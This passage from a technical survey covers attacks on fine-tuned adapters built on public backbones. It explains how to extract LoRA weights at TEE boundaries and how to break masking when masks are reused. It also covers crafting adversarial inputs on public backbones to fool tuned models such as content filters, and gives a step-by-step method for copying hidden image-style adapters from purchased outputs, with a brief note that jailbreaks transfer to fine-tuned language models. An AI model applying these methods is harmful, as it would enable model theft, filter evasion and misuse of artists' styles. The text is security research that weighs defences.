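where U is a known table of 16 directions and C is an unknown table with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each new output gives only 16 equations about C, which has 65,536 unknowns, so the attacker needs 4,096 independent inputs in total. That is as many as for a matrix of full rank. Low rank doesn't reduce the number because the adapter could respond in any way to a direction that the attacker has never tried.

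But 4,096 inputs are not many, because each token that passes through the model gives one input to every adapter. If the inputs are independent, 21 replies of 200 tokens would be enough. The same replies can expose adapters throughout the network. In LLaMA-3 8B, the last feed-forward matrix in each layer has an input dimension of 14,336, so recovering its adapter would require 72 such replies.

Ordinary text may not give independent inputs in the first layer, because many models represent a repeated token by the same list there. An attacker who controls the GPU can avoid this problem by choosing x. Sending a list with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere returns the first column of BA, and moving the 1 to each of the other positions returns the other columns.

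Fewer inputs still give a partial copy that is exact for any combination of the inputs already tried. If the model's usual values lie mostly in a few hundred directions, a few hundred tokens may be enough for a useful copy.

The attacker gets only the product BA, which is all they need. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that A and B cannot be separated, because BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible r by r matrix M.

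### Working back from the final answers

An attacker who sees only the finished model's answers has a much harder problem. The first adapter changes the input to every later one, so the attacker no longer knows x. Each adapter's output passes through attention and other non-linear steps, where its effects mix with those of the other adapters. The equations relating the secret weights to the answers are therefore no longer linear. The attacker also can't freely choose the values inside the network, because a customer can send only tokens.

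A very small delta might be an exception. Its weight changes δ alter the answers by roughly Jδ, as in the calculation for subliminal learning, so the attacker can compute the sensitivities J from the public backbone and solve for δ. But the error grows with the square of the delta's size, and it is unclear whether any useful adapter is small enough. An attacker who repeatedly recalculates J to correct the error is more or less training a copy.

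There is a theorem for a much simpler model. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, consider one attention layer with a single head, meaning that it compares tokens in only one way. The layer has a secret d by d matrix W, which decides how much attention each input vector gets, and a secret list v, which turns the result into a single number. The attacker can send any vectors and recovers both secrets as follows:

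1. Send one vector x. With nothing else to attend to, the layer returns x · v, so d such queries reveal v.
2. Send two vectors, a + b followed by b. The layer returns b · v + σ(aᵀWb)(a · v), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).
3. Everything in that expression except σ(aᵀWb) is now known, so solve for it and invert σ. This gives aᵀWb, which is one linear equation about W.
4. Repeat step 3 with different vectors until the equations determine W.

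Recovering a general W takes about d² queries, or 16.8 million for a width d of 4,096. If W has rank r, a number of queries proportional to r × d is enough. Low rank reduces the number of queries here because each query returns a single number, whereas each query at the edge of the TEE returned 4,096 numbers, most of them redundant.

The theorem doesn't cover LoRA, but the same argument should apply to a low-rank change to a public W₀. The attacker can calculate aᵀW₀b and subtract it, which leaves an equation involving only the change.

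Bhattamishra and colleagues also show that the attack still works when the answers contain small errors. Under stronger assumptions, it works even if the layer reveals only whether its result is positive. The method doesn't extend to layers with several heads, because different weights can then produce the same function. For example, two heads that attend to the same things can split their combined output in any proportion. This ambiguity offers little protection by itself, since a thief could use any split that worked, but Bhattamishra and colleagues leave learning such layers to future work.

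Real language models have many heads and dozens of layers, and customers can't send them arbitrary vectors. According to Carlini and colleagues, earlier attacks that recovered whole models exactly worked only on small networks that used ReLU, a simple non-linear step. The theorem is therefore evidence that attention doesn't inherently hide its weights, but it doesn't give a method for attacking a deployed chatbot.

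In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the case of a secret adapter on a known backbone. They sent the same inputs to the tuned and public models and trained a classifier to infer facts about the adapter from the differences between the answers, but they didn't try to recover A and B.

When the service returned all its scores, the classifier often identified which of four kinds of customization, such as LoRA or a task head, the owner had used. It was right in 8 of 12 cases for BERT and 21 of 24 for RoBERTa, a related model. It also placed BERT's LoRA adapters in the correct one of three rank ranges in 8 of 9 cases, but for a newer model on the same task it was right in only 4 of 9, which is consistent with chance. When the service returned only labels, the classifier did no better than chance.

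Knowing the structure didn't let the attacker copy the model with fewer queries. The attacker needed 200 queries to reach 80% agreement, including those used to find the structure, while training a copy on the model's answers took only 100.

The method succeeded most clearly at recognizing a particular adapter. It could usually distinguish two services running the same adapter from two running adapters that their owners had trained separately in the same way. It ranked a true match above a false one about 94% of the time, though the final test covered only five adapters. An owner could use this to check whether a rival's service runs a stolen adapter, if the service returns its scores.

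### How masking hides the traffic

TEESlice prevents the attack at the edge of the TEE by masking its traffic. The GPU receives x + m, where m is a random list, and the TEE subtracts W₀m from what comes back:

W₀(x + m) − W₀m = W₀x

A small example shows why the masked value reveals nothing about x. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 101, so that 102 becomes 1, and the public weight is 3. To multiply x = 7 by 3, the TEE picks a random mask, say 58, and sends 7 + 58 = 65 to the GPU. The GPU returns 3 × 65 = 195, which wraps around to 94. The TEE subtracts 3 × 58 = 174, which wraps around to 73, and gets 21. The 65 could have come from any x from 0 to 100, because exactly one mask turns each x into 65 and all masks are equally likely.

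This depends on using each mask only once. If the TEE uses m for both x₁ and x₂, the device's owner can subtract one message from the other and learn x₁ − x₂.

Fresh masks are slow because computing W₀m takes as much work as computing W₀x, the multiplication that the TEE was meant to avoid. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* reports that for LLaMA-3 8B, with only one matrix per layer masked, computing the mask's effect inside the TEE took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token. With a prompt of 128 tokens, the first word of the reply arrived after 187 seconds.

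### Why reused masks fail

A tempting shortcut is to prepare ten random lists n₁ to n₁₀ in advance, along with the products W₀n₁ to W₀n₁₀. For each message, the TEE picks ten random coefficients and combines the lists into a mask:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α₁₀n₁₀

The TEE uses the same coefficients to combine the stored products into W₀m, which avoids the large multiplication. In the test with LLaMA-3 8B, this cut the wait for the first word from 187 seconds to 3.6 seconds.

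The masks look different each time, but they all lie in the same ten-dimensional space, while the lists they hide have thousands of dimensions. The 2026 attack on a system like TransLinkGuard, which locks a model by shuffling its weights, uses this fact:

1. The device's owner feeds zeros into the TEE's masking step, so each message that comes out contains only a mask.
2. After ten independent messages, further masks are combinations of earlier ones. The owner now knows the whole space of masks.
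3. The owner builds a linear filter that turns every list in that space into zeros. Applied to a masked message, it removes the mask and leaves most of the hidden list intact.
4. The owner feeds in lists with a single 1 and uses the filter to see where the secret shuffle moves each position.

The attack took 14,346 queries and about six minutes per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, and about 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. It failed with fewer than ten messages in step 2 and always succeeded with ten. Preparing more lists, or combining a random subset of them each time, only slowed the attack. The researchers measured the speeds on real hardware but ran the attacks on their own simulations of the protocols, so the results apply to products that take this shortcut, not to masking in general.

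In a design like TEESlice, where x never leaves the TEE unmasked, the device's owner couldn't feed in zeros directly but could run the same input 11 times. The hidden x would be the same each time, so subtracting the first message from each of the other ten would leave ten differences between masks, which would normally be enough to build the filter.

The filter would then expose nearly all of each list entering the public layers. The owner could use the lists entering two consecutive layers to try to work out what the adapter added between them, which would bring back the linear equations that masking removes. The 2026 experiments didn't include this case, but the risk is a good reason not to reuse masks with a secret adapter.

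The provider can save time more safely by preparing many masks in advance and having the TEE use each one only once. The TEE can regenerate m from a short secret seed, so it needs to store only W₀m, in encrypted form. In the LLaMA-3 8B example, with one matrix per layer, each token requires 4,096 stored numbers per layer. At four bytes per number and 32 layers, a 200-token reply uses up about 105 megabytes of this stored data, and the device needs a new supply before it can write the next reply.

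## Using the public backbone to attack its tuned descendants

A public backbone can also help an attacker who doesn't want to copy the delta. An adversarial input is an ordinary input with small changes chosen to make a model get it wrong. An attacker can craft one on a downloaded backbone, then use it against a model someone else tuned from it. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a content filter, for example, only needs the filter to fail on that picture. Sealing the filter's delta doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't use the delta.

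Attackers can also craft adversarial inputs on a substitute model trained on the victim's answers, but working from the public backbone takes no queries.

### How a small change moves the features

A colour picture has three brightness values per pixel, each from 0 to 255. The attacks below typically change each value by at most 8 or 10, which is hard to see. If f(x) is the list of features that the backbone computes from a picture x, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that minimizes

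cos(f(x + δ), f(x)), with every value in δ between −ε and ε,

where ε is the limit. The cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. This objective needs no labels and no knowledge of the victim's task.

Random noise of the same size does little harm because its effects mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose changes that add up. Suppose a feature is the sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 color picture, each multiplied by 1 or −1. If each value moves up or down by 10 at random, the feature typically moves by about 3,900. If the attacker picks the direction of every change, the feature moves by 1.5 million, 388 times as far. A real network is more complicated than a sum, but an attacker who has its weights can calculate which way to move each value, take a small step and calculate again.

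Now let e(x) be whatever tuning added to the features, so that the tuned model computes f′(x) = f(x) + e(x). The perturbation moves the tuned features by

f′(x + δ) − f′(x) = [f(x + δ) − f(x)] + [e(x + δ) − e(x)].

The attacker has made the first bracket large. Tuning protects the features only if the second bracket cancels much of the first, and ordinary training for accuracy doesn't encourage this cancellation. A small delta that preserves most of the backbone's features therefore tends to preserve their weaknesses.

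### The attacks up to 2024

An early attack of this kind, AdvEncoder, used the same perturbation for every picture. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, tested it on 14 small public encoders with a perturbation limit of 10. Its average success rate ranged from 61% to 88% across the encoders. A second version replaced 3% of the picture with a visible patch and succeeded 78% to 95% of the time. The attacker knew neither the encoder's pretraining data nor the victim's task.

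Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, instead made a separate perturbation for each picture. They found that the most vulnerable layers were the first, middle or last ones, depending on the backbone's pretraining method. Their attack starts with the first layer. If it can't disrupt that layer enough, it attacks the later two thirds of the network together, finds the four layers that changed most and concentrates on those.

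The victims were versions of ViT-Base tuned for ten tasks, and the limit was again 10. AugReg, MAE and DINO are pretraining methods, and AdaptFormer is an adapter that runs alongside the feed-forward layers. The table gives the victims' average error rates under attack.

| How the owner tuned the model | AugReg | MAE | DINO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 96.4% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 93.1% |
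| LoRA | 95.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| AdaptFormer | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 95.3% |

These rates include mistakes the victims would have made anyway, but they are still very high. For comparison, random guessing on a task with ten categories is wrong 90% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that adapters make a model more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does, because the frozen weights preserve the backbone's weaknesses. The table gives only weak evidence for this, much weaker than the evidence that adapters don't protect a model. Nearly all of the two-point difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning comes from DINO, and most of that comes from one task, reading house numbers, where the error rate was 78% with LoRA and 37% with full fine-tuning. With AugReg, the LoRA models were slightly harder to fool.

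Tuning can still interfere with an attack, because the best direction to change a pixel depends on every layer between that pixel and the features, and tuning alters some of those layers. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) added random noise when calculating the perturbation, so that it depended less on the backbone's exact weights. SAM, the Segment Anything Model, is a public model that outlines objects in pictures. The attacked models included a version tuned with LoRA to outline organs in CT scans and others that used adapters to find shadows or camouflaged objects.

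On the CT scans, a standard attack with a limit of 10 cut the victim's overlap with the correct outlines from 81.9% to 40.8%. Adding the noise cut the overlap to 6.3%, and the full method, which also starts from a perturbation prepared in advance, cut it to 5.2%. The noise helped much less with camouflaged objects. Those pictures resemble SAM's original training images, and the standard attack already worked well on them.

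### What the later attacks changed

By the end of 2024, researchers had shown that attacks on a public backbone could seriously damage models tuned from it. Later work examined how much the secret part of a model helps protect it, and how precisely an attacker can control the result.

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) compared attackers who knew the victim's task head with attackers who knew only the backbone. They froze a small version of DINOv2, a public image model, and trained one head to classify pictures and another to label each region of a picture. Attackers could change each pixel value by at most 8, with a further target for overall distortion that works out to a typical change of about 2.6 per value.

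| What the attacker used | Classification accuracy | Region-labelling score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Backbone and classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Backbone and region-labelling head | 40.6% | 9.2 |
| Backbone only | 0.1% | 11.6 |

The backbone-only row is for the most effective version of the attack, which targets the features of individual image patches. Keeping the head secret gave almost no protection here, because the attacker would have done little better by knowing the right one. The backbone-only attack also did serious damage on both tasks with the same altered image.

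The method also works on models that answer questions about pictures. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the image encoder of PaliGemma, a public model that combines an encoder with a much larger language model. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions, and from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions with other non-numerical answers.

All these attacks cause errors without choosing which ones. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, published in May, let the attacker steer the answer. The attacker picks a target picture xₜ and trains a generator to produce perturbations that make

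‖f(x + δ) − f(xₜ)‖

as small as possible. If the features of the two pictures match, any task head on that backbone must give them the same answer, whatever its secret weights are. An attacker who wants a content filter to answer "harmless" could use a picture that the filter already accepts as the target.

Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders with nine combinations of the attacker's pictures and the victim's task. The average success rate ranged from 61% to 100%, and was lowest when the attacker trained the generator on small pictures from CIFAR-10 and the victim classified animals from a different collection. Against CLIP, a widely used public model that relates pictures to text, the averages were 89% to 99.7%. Lei and colleagues give no numerical limit for the perturbation, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Making the attack stronger also made the changes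 noticeable.

A December 2025 study found that jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a language model's safety rules, can carry over from a public model to versions fine-tuned from it.

### Finding out which backbone a service uses

The identity of a backbone rarely stays secret for long, so an owner can't rely on withholding it to prevent these attacks. Outsiders soon identified the backbone of Cursor's Composer 2, and Fu and colleagues' method can often identify the encoder behind an image service.

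An attacker who sees only the tuned model's labels could also use adversarial pictures to identify its backbone. Suppose the attacker takes 20 pictures and makes an altered version of each on every one of ten candidate backbones. Sending the originals and the altered versions takes 220 queries. If one backbone's pictures change 18 of the 20 answers and each of the other sets changes about six, that backbone is probably the right one. This test is hypothetical, and tuning would make the difference less clear.

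An attacker may not need the exact backbone. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, crafted pictures on public CLIP encoders with a limit of 8 and tested them on more than 20 models built from CLIP. One region-labelling model, FC-CLIP, scored 57.0 on ordinary pictures. Pictures crafted on its own type of encoder cut the score to 0.9, and pictures crafted on a very different CLIP encoder cut it to 24.8. The mismatch weakened the attack, but FC-CLIP still lost more than half its score. For two other victims, the mismatched encoder produced the stronger attack.

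The effect was weaker on questions about pictures. The score of LLaVA, another model that combines vision and language, fell from 54.1% to 37.6% under the stronger of two mismatched attacks. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models can guess some answers from the wording of the question.

All these victim models were pretrained with CLIP's general approach, which probably helped the attacks carry over. When Hu and colleagues crafted pictures on encoders trained for ordinary classification, the attacks were much weaker. Pulfer and colleagues compared 18 public models and found that attacks seldom carried over from one to another. The exceptions followed no clear pattern, and even models from the same family didn't consistently share weaknesses.

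The targeted attack worked much better on some encoders than on others. When Lei and colleagues trained the generator on an encoder called SwAV, its success rate in steering the answers of eight other encoders ranged from 3.6% to 93%. All the encoders had the same architecture and had learned from the same pictures, so unrelated public models may be harder to attack this way.

Hiding the backbone is therefore an unreliable defence, though it takes the owner little effort. It works best when attacks don't transfer between models, but that is also when an attacker should be able to identify the backbone most clearly by trying each candidate.

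### Changing more of the backbone

If the problem is that tuning leaves the backbone's features intact, the owner could change more of them. Pulfer and colleagues tested this by tuning three public models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, then attacking them with pictures crafted using the untuned versions. The table gives accuracy under attack, so higher is better for the owner.

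| Backbone | Frozen, new head only | LoRA, rank 8 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gave very little protection, while full fine-tuning stopped most of the attack. This conflicts sharply with the results of Zheng and colleagues, whose attack caused a 93% error rate in fully tuned models. Lei and colleagues' attack also worked against six fully tuned encoders, with average success rates of 84% to 100%.

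Differences in attack strength probably explain some of the conflict. Judging by their step sizes, Zheng and colleagues probably changed most pixel values by close to the limit of 10, far more than the typical change of 2.6 in the Pulfer experiments. They also attacked the most vulnerable layers, while Pulfer and colleagues attacked the features at the end of the network.

The amount of tuning may matter just as much. ImageNet has over a million training pictures, enough to move a network's weights far from their starting values. Lei and colleagues tuned their victims on a much smaller collection and attribute their result to the encoders having barely changed. If that is right, allowing tuning to change every weight adds little security unless training changes the features a lot. Running the same attack on models whose features had moved by different amounts during tuning would help settle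 this.

None of these experiments measured how much the extra tuning reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. For an owner who wants to seal the delta on a customer's device, the larger drawback is speed. A delta that changes every layer substantially may be too large to seal separately, and running the whole model inside a TEE is slow. Small, low-rank deltas are the easiest to seal, but they also leave the most of the public backbone unchanged for an attacker to exploit.

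### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training adds altered pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. In the second bracket of the earlier equation, this pushes the model to cancel the attacker's changes. Zheng and colleagues tried it while tuning three backbones on CIFAR-10. They trained one set of models on pictures from their own attack and another on pictures from PAP, an older attack that uses the same perturbation for every picture. The perturbation limit was 4 in training and 10 in the tests.

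| Backbone | Attack used in training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under the Downstream Transfer Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | Downstream Transfer Attack | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| AugReg | PAP | 97.7% | 26.3% |
| MAE | Downstream Transfer Attack | 96.4% | 94.5% |
| MAE | PAP | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| DINO | Downstream Transfer Attack | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| DINO | PAP | 98.3% | 24.4% |

Training on the stronger attack worked very well, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. With AugReg, accuracy was 7.2 points lower than after training on PAP, which means about four times as many mistakes. With DINO it was 9.2 points lower. Only MAE gained protection with almost no loss of accuracy, and there the older attack worked just as well for training. An owner who trains against a weak attack can thus end up with a model that seems accurate and robust until someone tries a stronger attack.

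The results probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker still crafted pictures on the ordinary public backbone. An attacker who expected this defence could tune their own copy of the backbone in the same way and craft pictures on that instead.

An owner can also start from a public backbone that already resists attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested one whose developers had used adversarial training with a limit of 8 during pretraining. Even though the attacker had the same backbone, the error rate fell below 30% for fully tuned models and below 45% for LoRA models. This protection suits a public backbone because it doesn't depend on secrecy. LoRA's error rate was almost ten points higher than full fine-tuning's, although the two had similar accuracy on ordinary pictures. This is better evidence than the main results that adapters can be the weaker choice.

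Robust pretraining didn't stop every attack. When Zhou and colleagues used it on one encoder, AdvEncoder's perturbation became only slightly less effective, and making it stronger restored its effect. The patch was unaffected, which isn't surprising, since training against tiny changes across a whole image doesn't prepare a model for a small area that has changed completely.

Choosing a larger backbone may help a little. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, the average error rate was 93% for a small vision transformer and 75% for a large one. But the figures for the medium-sized model don't match those in their main results, so the trend is uncertain.

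The easiest defence is to alter each picture before the model processes it. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations don't withstand resizing or flipping. Flipping pictures from left to right lowered their classifier's ordinary accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.9%, and heavy JPEG compression lowered it to 95.8%. However, an attacker can plan for such changes. Hu and colleagues randomly resized their pictures while crafting the perturbations, which made the attack considerably stronger. A defence that only resizes pictures would therefore probably stop only attackers who hadn't planned for it.

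## Reproducing style and character adapters of image generators

Adapters for image generators are trained on pictures, which are also what the generators produce, so a seller who hides an adapter's file but sells its pictures is also selling training data for another adapter. This probably makes style and character adapters the easiest deltas to copy, though most of the evidence is indirect.

### Making a style LoRA

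Open generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. To train one, a developer takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. The denoising network predicts ε from xₜ and the picture's caption, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. Training a LoRA this way changes only A and B.

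A few pictures are enough to train a style adapter. Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024), in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, made 30 LoRAs for each of 140 artists, using 15 artworks per adapter. They used a program to caption each artwork and put a made-up trigger word before the caption. Users can later call up the style by including that word in a prompt. Because the caption already describes the subject, training tends to attach whatever it leaves out, such as the brushwork and colours, to the trigger word. For a character adapter, captions usually mention the pose and background but leave out the face and costume, which should stay the same.

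Each of these adapters had rank 16 and contained about 6 million numbers, or 12 megabytes at two bytes per number. Training one took about ten minutes on one graphics card. Adapters for larger generators take longer to train, about five hours for a newer open model called Flux. *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward* (2026) describes a method that replaces the training with a single pass through a network.

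### Selling pictures without the file

Civitai, a website where people share image models, hosted more than 225,000 adapters in May 2025, 97% of them LoRAs. Civitai's *Introducing Usage Control* (2025) announced an option that stops users from downloading a model but lets them generate pictures with it on the site. Creators receive part of what users spend on generating pictures with their models, plus an optional tip set at 25% by default. Adobe offers companies a similar service. According to its *Custom Models*, Adobe hosts style models trained for customers, who request pictures by model ID.

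Keeping the adapter file private lets the owner withdraw the adapter later, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. After Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, users copied more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported.

However, a site that hides an adapter's file may still disclose most of what a copier needs to know. Civitai's programming guide *Model versions* shows that each model version's record has fields for its base model and trigger words, alongside the field that controls downloads.

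If a service doesn't name its base model, a customer can test whether it uses a particular one. Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) describe such a test in *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*. They request several pictures with the same prompt and estimate the number of independent ways each picture could vary and still look like the model's work. They then compare the spread of these estimates with the spread for a known base model. In tests with five LoRAs and five unrelated models, this method ranked relatives of the base above unrelated models 85.5% of the time. It separated the untuned base from its LoRAs perfectly, though ten models are a small sample.

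### From bought pictures to a new adapter

When Wang and colleagues copied image classifiers, they had to supply the pictures and got back only labels or probabilities. With a generator, the customer writes a prompt and receives a picture that fits it, which is already a captioned training example. A copier could use such pictures as follows:

1. Write prompts that include the trigger word and cover many subjects, angles and settings, and buy one picture for each.
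2. Discard duplicates and defective pictures.
3. Caption the rest, either with the original prompts or with a captioning program, and replace the owner's trigger word with a new one.
4. Train a LoRA on the same public generator with ordinary settings.
5. Give new prompts to the original service, the copy and the untuned generator, and compare the pictures. The untuned generator is the control.

The prompts used in the first step affect how well the pictures show the style. Liu and colleagues found that prompts describing an artist's typical subjects produced pictures closer to the real works than generic prompts did. A copier who doesn't know those subjects can often guess them from the sample pictures that advertise an adapter.

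The second step matters because few-shot adapters make mistakes. *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025) counted four kinds of mistake in its models' outputs: copies of training pictures, defective figures, duplicates and pictures with several characters. If a copier leaves defective pictures in the training set, the new adapter may learn the defects as part of the style.

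Copying an adapter can also exaggerate its style. Image generators usually amplify the difference between their predictions with and without the prompt, a technique called guidance. A copy trained on guided pictures applies the effect twice if it also uses guidance, so the copier might need a lower guidance setting.

### How many pictures it takes

No study seems to have tested this procedure on a hidden LoRA, so the claim that it works is an inference from related experiments. Despite their paper's title, Liu and colleagues trained all their LoRAs on real artworks or photographs, and used generated pictures only to compare styles.

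Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a copier wouldn't need the owner's original pictures. Adapters trained on different selections of an artist's work ended up with similar weights. When the researchers grouped new adapters by weights alone, the groups scored 96.5 on an index where 100 means a perfect match with the artists. Matching by weights also worked well for adapters that had no training pictures in common. But all these adapters were trained with the same settings, and similar weights don't guarantee that two adapters produce equally good pictures.

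Other researchers have trained LoRAs on generated pictures for different purposes. In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained each identity adapter on 25 to 50 generated pictures. The closest case to copying a hidden adapter comes from *Customization under Fire*, a study of tampering with shared adapters, in which Chen, He and colleagues (2026) imitated seven popular Civitai LoRAs using 30 generated pictures each plus public samples.

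None of these studies shows how a copy's quality changes with the number of pictures. Liu and colleagues also trained adapters on three pictures, but they call that too few for a high-quality LoRA. Research on classifiers gives some indirect evidence about larger sets. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained classifiers on generated pictures and found that, for generators that did well with detailed captions, adding pictures helped less when five pictures shared each caption. *LoFT* (2025) compared four ways of generating training pictures on ten datasets. The best method trained a LoRA on each real picture and combined the LoRAs, producing pictures that were both faithful and varied. If style adapters behave similarly, 30 pictures from 30 prompts should produce a better copy than 30 pictures from one prompt.

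Training the copy on a narrow set of pictures can also limit what it can draw later. *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* (2023) found that when all the training pictures showed one kind of object, making the adapter larger and stronger could worsen its pictures of other things. It also found that some styles needed more training than others, so no single number of pictures will suit every adapter.

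Reproducing a style or character adapter probably takes far fewer pictures than the 10,000 queries that Wang and colleagues used on classifiers. If 15 to 50 pictures are enough, a query limit is almost useless, because a customer illustrating one children's book might buy more than that.

According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), Civitai refuses to publish a file that is already live on another creator's model. A check for identical files can catch a stolen adapter, but it wouldn't catch a copy trained from scratch on bought pictures, because the copy has different weights.

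### Measuring style and identity

A copy can look convincing in a few chosen pictures, so a fair comparison needs a measure that covers many. Most measures compare features that a network computes from the pictures. Let φ(y) be a picture's features, scaled to length 1, and let μ be the average direction of the reference pictures' features. Qiu and colleagues measure the discrepancy as

1 − the average of φ(y) · μ over the generated pictures,

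so a lower value means a closer match. What the measure captures depends on the network. CSD and ALADIN are designed to compare styles, while CLIP and DINO respond to a picture's general content. For real people, a face-recognition network can measure identity.

Averaging features can give a copy a better score because it lacks variety. Suppose half of a character adapter's pictures show the character from the front, with features (1, 0), and half from the side, with features (0, 1). The average direction is (0.71, 0.71). A copy that always produces the same three-quarter view, with features (0.71, 0.71), has a perfect discrepancy of 0, while the original adapter's pictures have a discrepancy of 0.29.

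Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Liu and colleagues used to check their adapters, avoids this problem by comparing the whole sets:

KID = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are the feature lists of two different pictures from one set, y and y′ are those of two different pictures from the other, and k measures the similarity between two feature lists. The result is close to zero when both sets have the same mix of pictures. A copy whose pictures resemble each other too much scores worse.

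| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CSD or ALADIN features | Style | Small differences between related artists |
| CLIP or DINO features | General content and appearance | Whether a match comes from the style or the subject |
| Face-recognition features | The identity of a face | Costume, hair and build; it may also fail on drawn faces |
| KID | Two whole sets of pictures, including their variety | Which pictures differ, and in what way |

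Liu and colleagues' results show that image features can miss differences between artists. On the grouping test where adapter weights scored 96.5, CSD features of the original artworks scored only 88.6. In one example, every image measure confused the Japanese printmaker Utagawa Kuniyoshi or his apprentice with other artists of the same school. A copy could therefore score well by matching the school and still be wrong in ways a collector would notice.

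Similarity scores can also be too low. In *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization*, the scores for some styles fell during training, though the researchers saw no matching decline in the pictures. They suggest that oversaturated colours might explain the drop. People should also compare the pictures themselves, preferably without knowing which adapter made them.

### What bought pictures may not show

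Someone copying an adapter can learn only from the pictures the service generates. If a pose appears in 1% of pictures, a set of 30 has a 26% chance of including it at least once, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance. Requesting the pose by name would improve those odds, but only if the copier thinks to ask for it.

A concept with its own trigger word can stay hidden much longer. When a list of values z reaches an adapted matrix, the squared size of the LoRA's contribution is

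‖BAz‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ² (vⱼ · z)²

where each vⱼ is a direction that the adapter responds to and σⱼ is the strength of the response. If z is at right angles to every vⱼ, the adapter adds nothing to that matrix's output. A character adapter could respond to one trigger word for everyday clothes and another for armour, and customers who only know the first might never see the armour.

Some owners hide concepts on purpose. Qiu and colleagues note that an uploader's trigger words and samples can be incomplete or misleading, and they developed a way to find what an adapter really learned. Their method searches for prompts that align with the directions vⱼ, without generating pictures, then generates pictures for a shortlist with and without the adapter. This requires the weights, so a site that hosts a hidden adapter could use the method but a customer couldn't. A customer would have to guess prompts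 and buy pictures for each guess. Hiding the weights therefore protects a secret concept from copiers, but it also stops customers from checking for a harmful one. Missing the secret concept matters little to most copiers, because they want the advertised style.

Hiding the file also stops outsiders from using the weights to infer what the training pictures show. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) predicted facial attributes of the training data from the weights of Stable Diffusion LoRAs. Their method ranked a true attribute above a false one about 90% of the time for faces and 74% of the time for birds, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the pictures an adapter generates may show many of the same attributes, and sometimes much more. When Liu and colleagues gave their three-picture adapters the exact captions used in training, the adapters produced memorized versions of the training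 pictures.

### The adapter's owner and the artist

Someone who copies a style adapter takes work from its maker, who may have had no right to imitate the artist's style. Liu and colleagues describe unauthorized imitation on model-sharing sites as a major concern for artists. Civitai says it can't see the licensing history of every model, so it makes creators responsible for complying with licences, even when they hide the file.

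Character adapters can also reproduce the likenesses of real people. Qiu and colleagues cite a study in which 33,804 of 221,304 Civitai models, about 15%, were flagged as targeting real individuals. The policy change described in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* concerned the interests of those individuals, not the interests of the adapters' makers.

Secrecy also protects less when the style belongs to an artist whose work is public. A rival can collect 15 of the artist's pictures and train an adapter directly, just as the first maker did. For a famous artist, the rival may not need an adapter. Liu and colleagues note that untuned generators already imitate well-known artists quite well, although they found that LoRAs matched artists' styles better on average than prompting the untuned generator with the artist's name. Secrecy protects more when the adapter's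 owner designed the character or style and never published the drawings used for training, though rivals can still train on the generated pictures the owner sells.

Keeping an adapter secret doesn't protect an artist whose work was used to train it without permission. Secrecy may even make the misuse harder to prove, because comparing adapters by their weights, as Liu and colleagues do, requires the adapter file.

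## Protecting the adapter and the user's input together

Users may have secrets to protect, as well as the adapter's owner. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li et al., 2024) mentions that Samsung banned outside language-model services after an employee leaked sensitive code to ChatGPT. Private inference should let such a company use someone else's model without showing its input to the model's owner or receiving the owner's secret weights. This is hard because computing the product BAx requires both the owner's B and A and the user's x.

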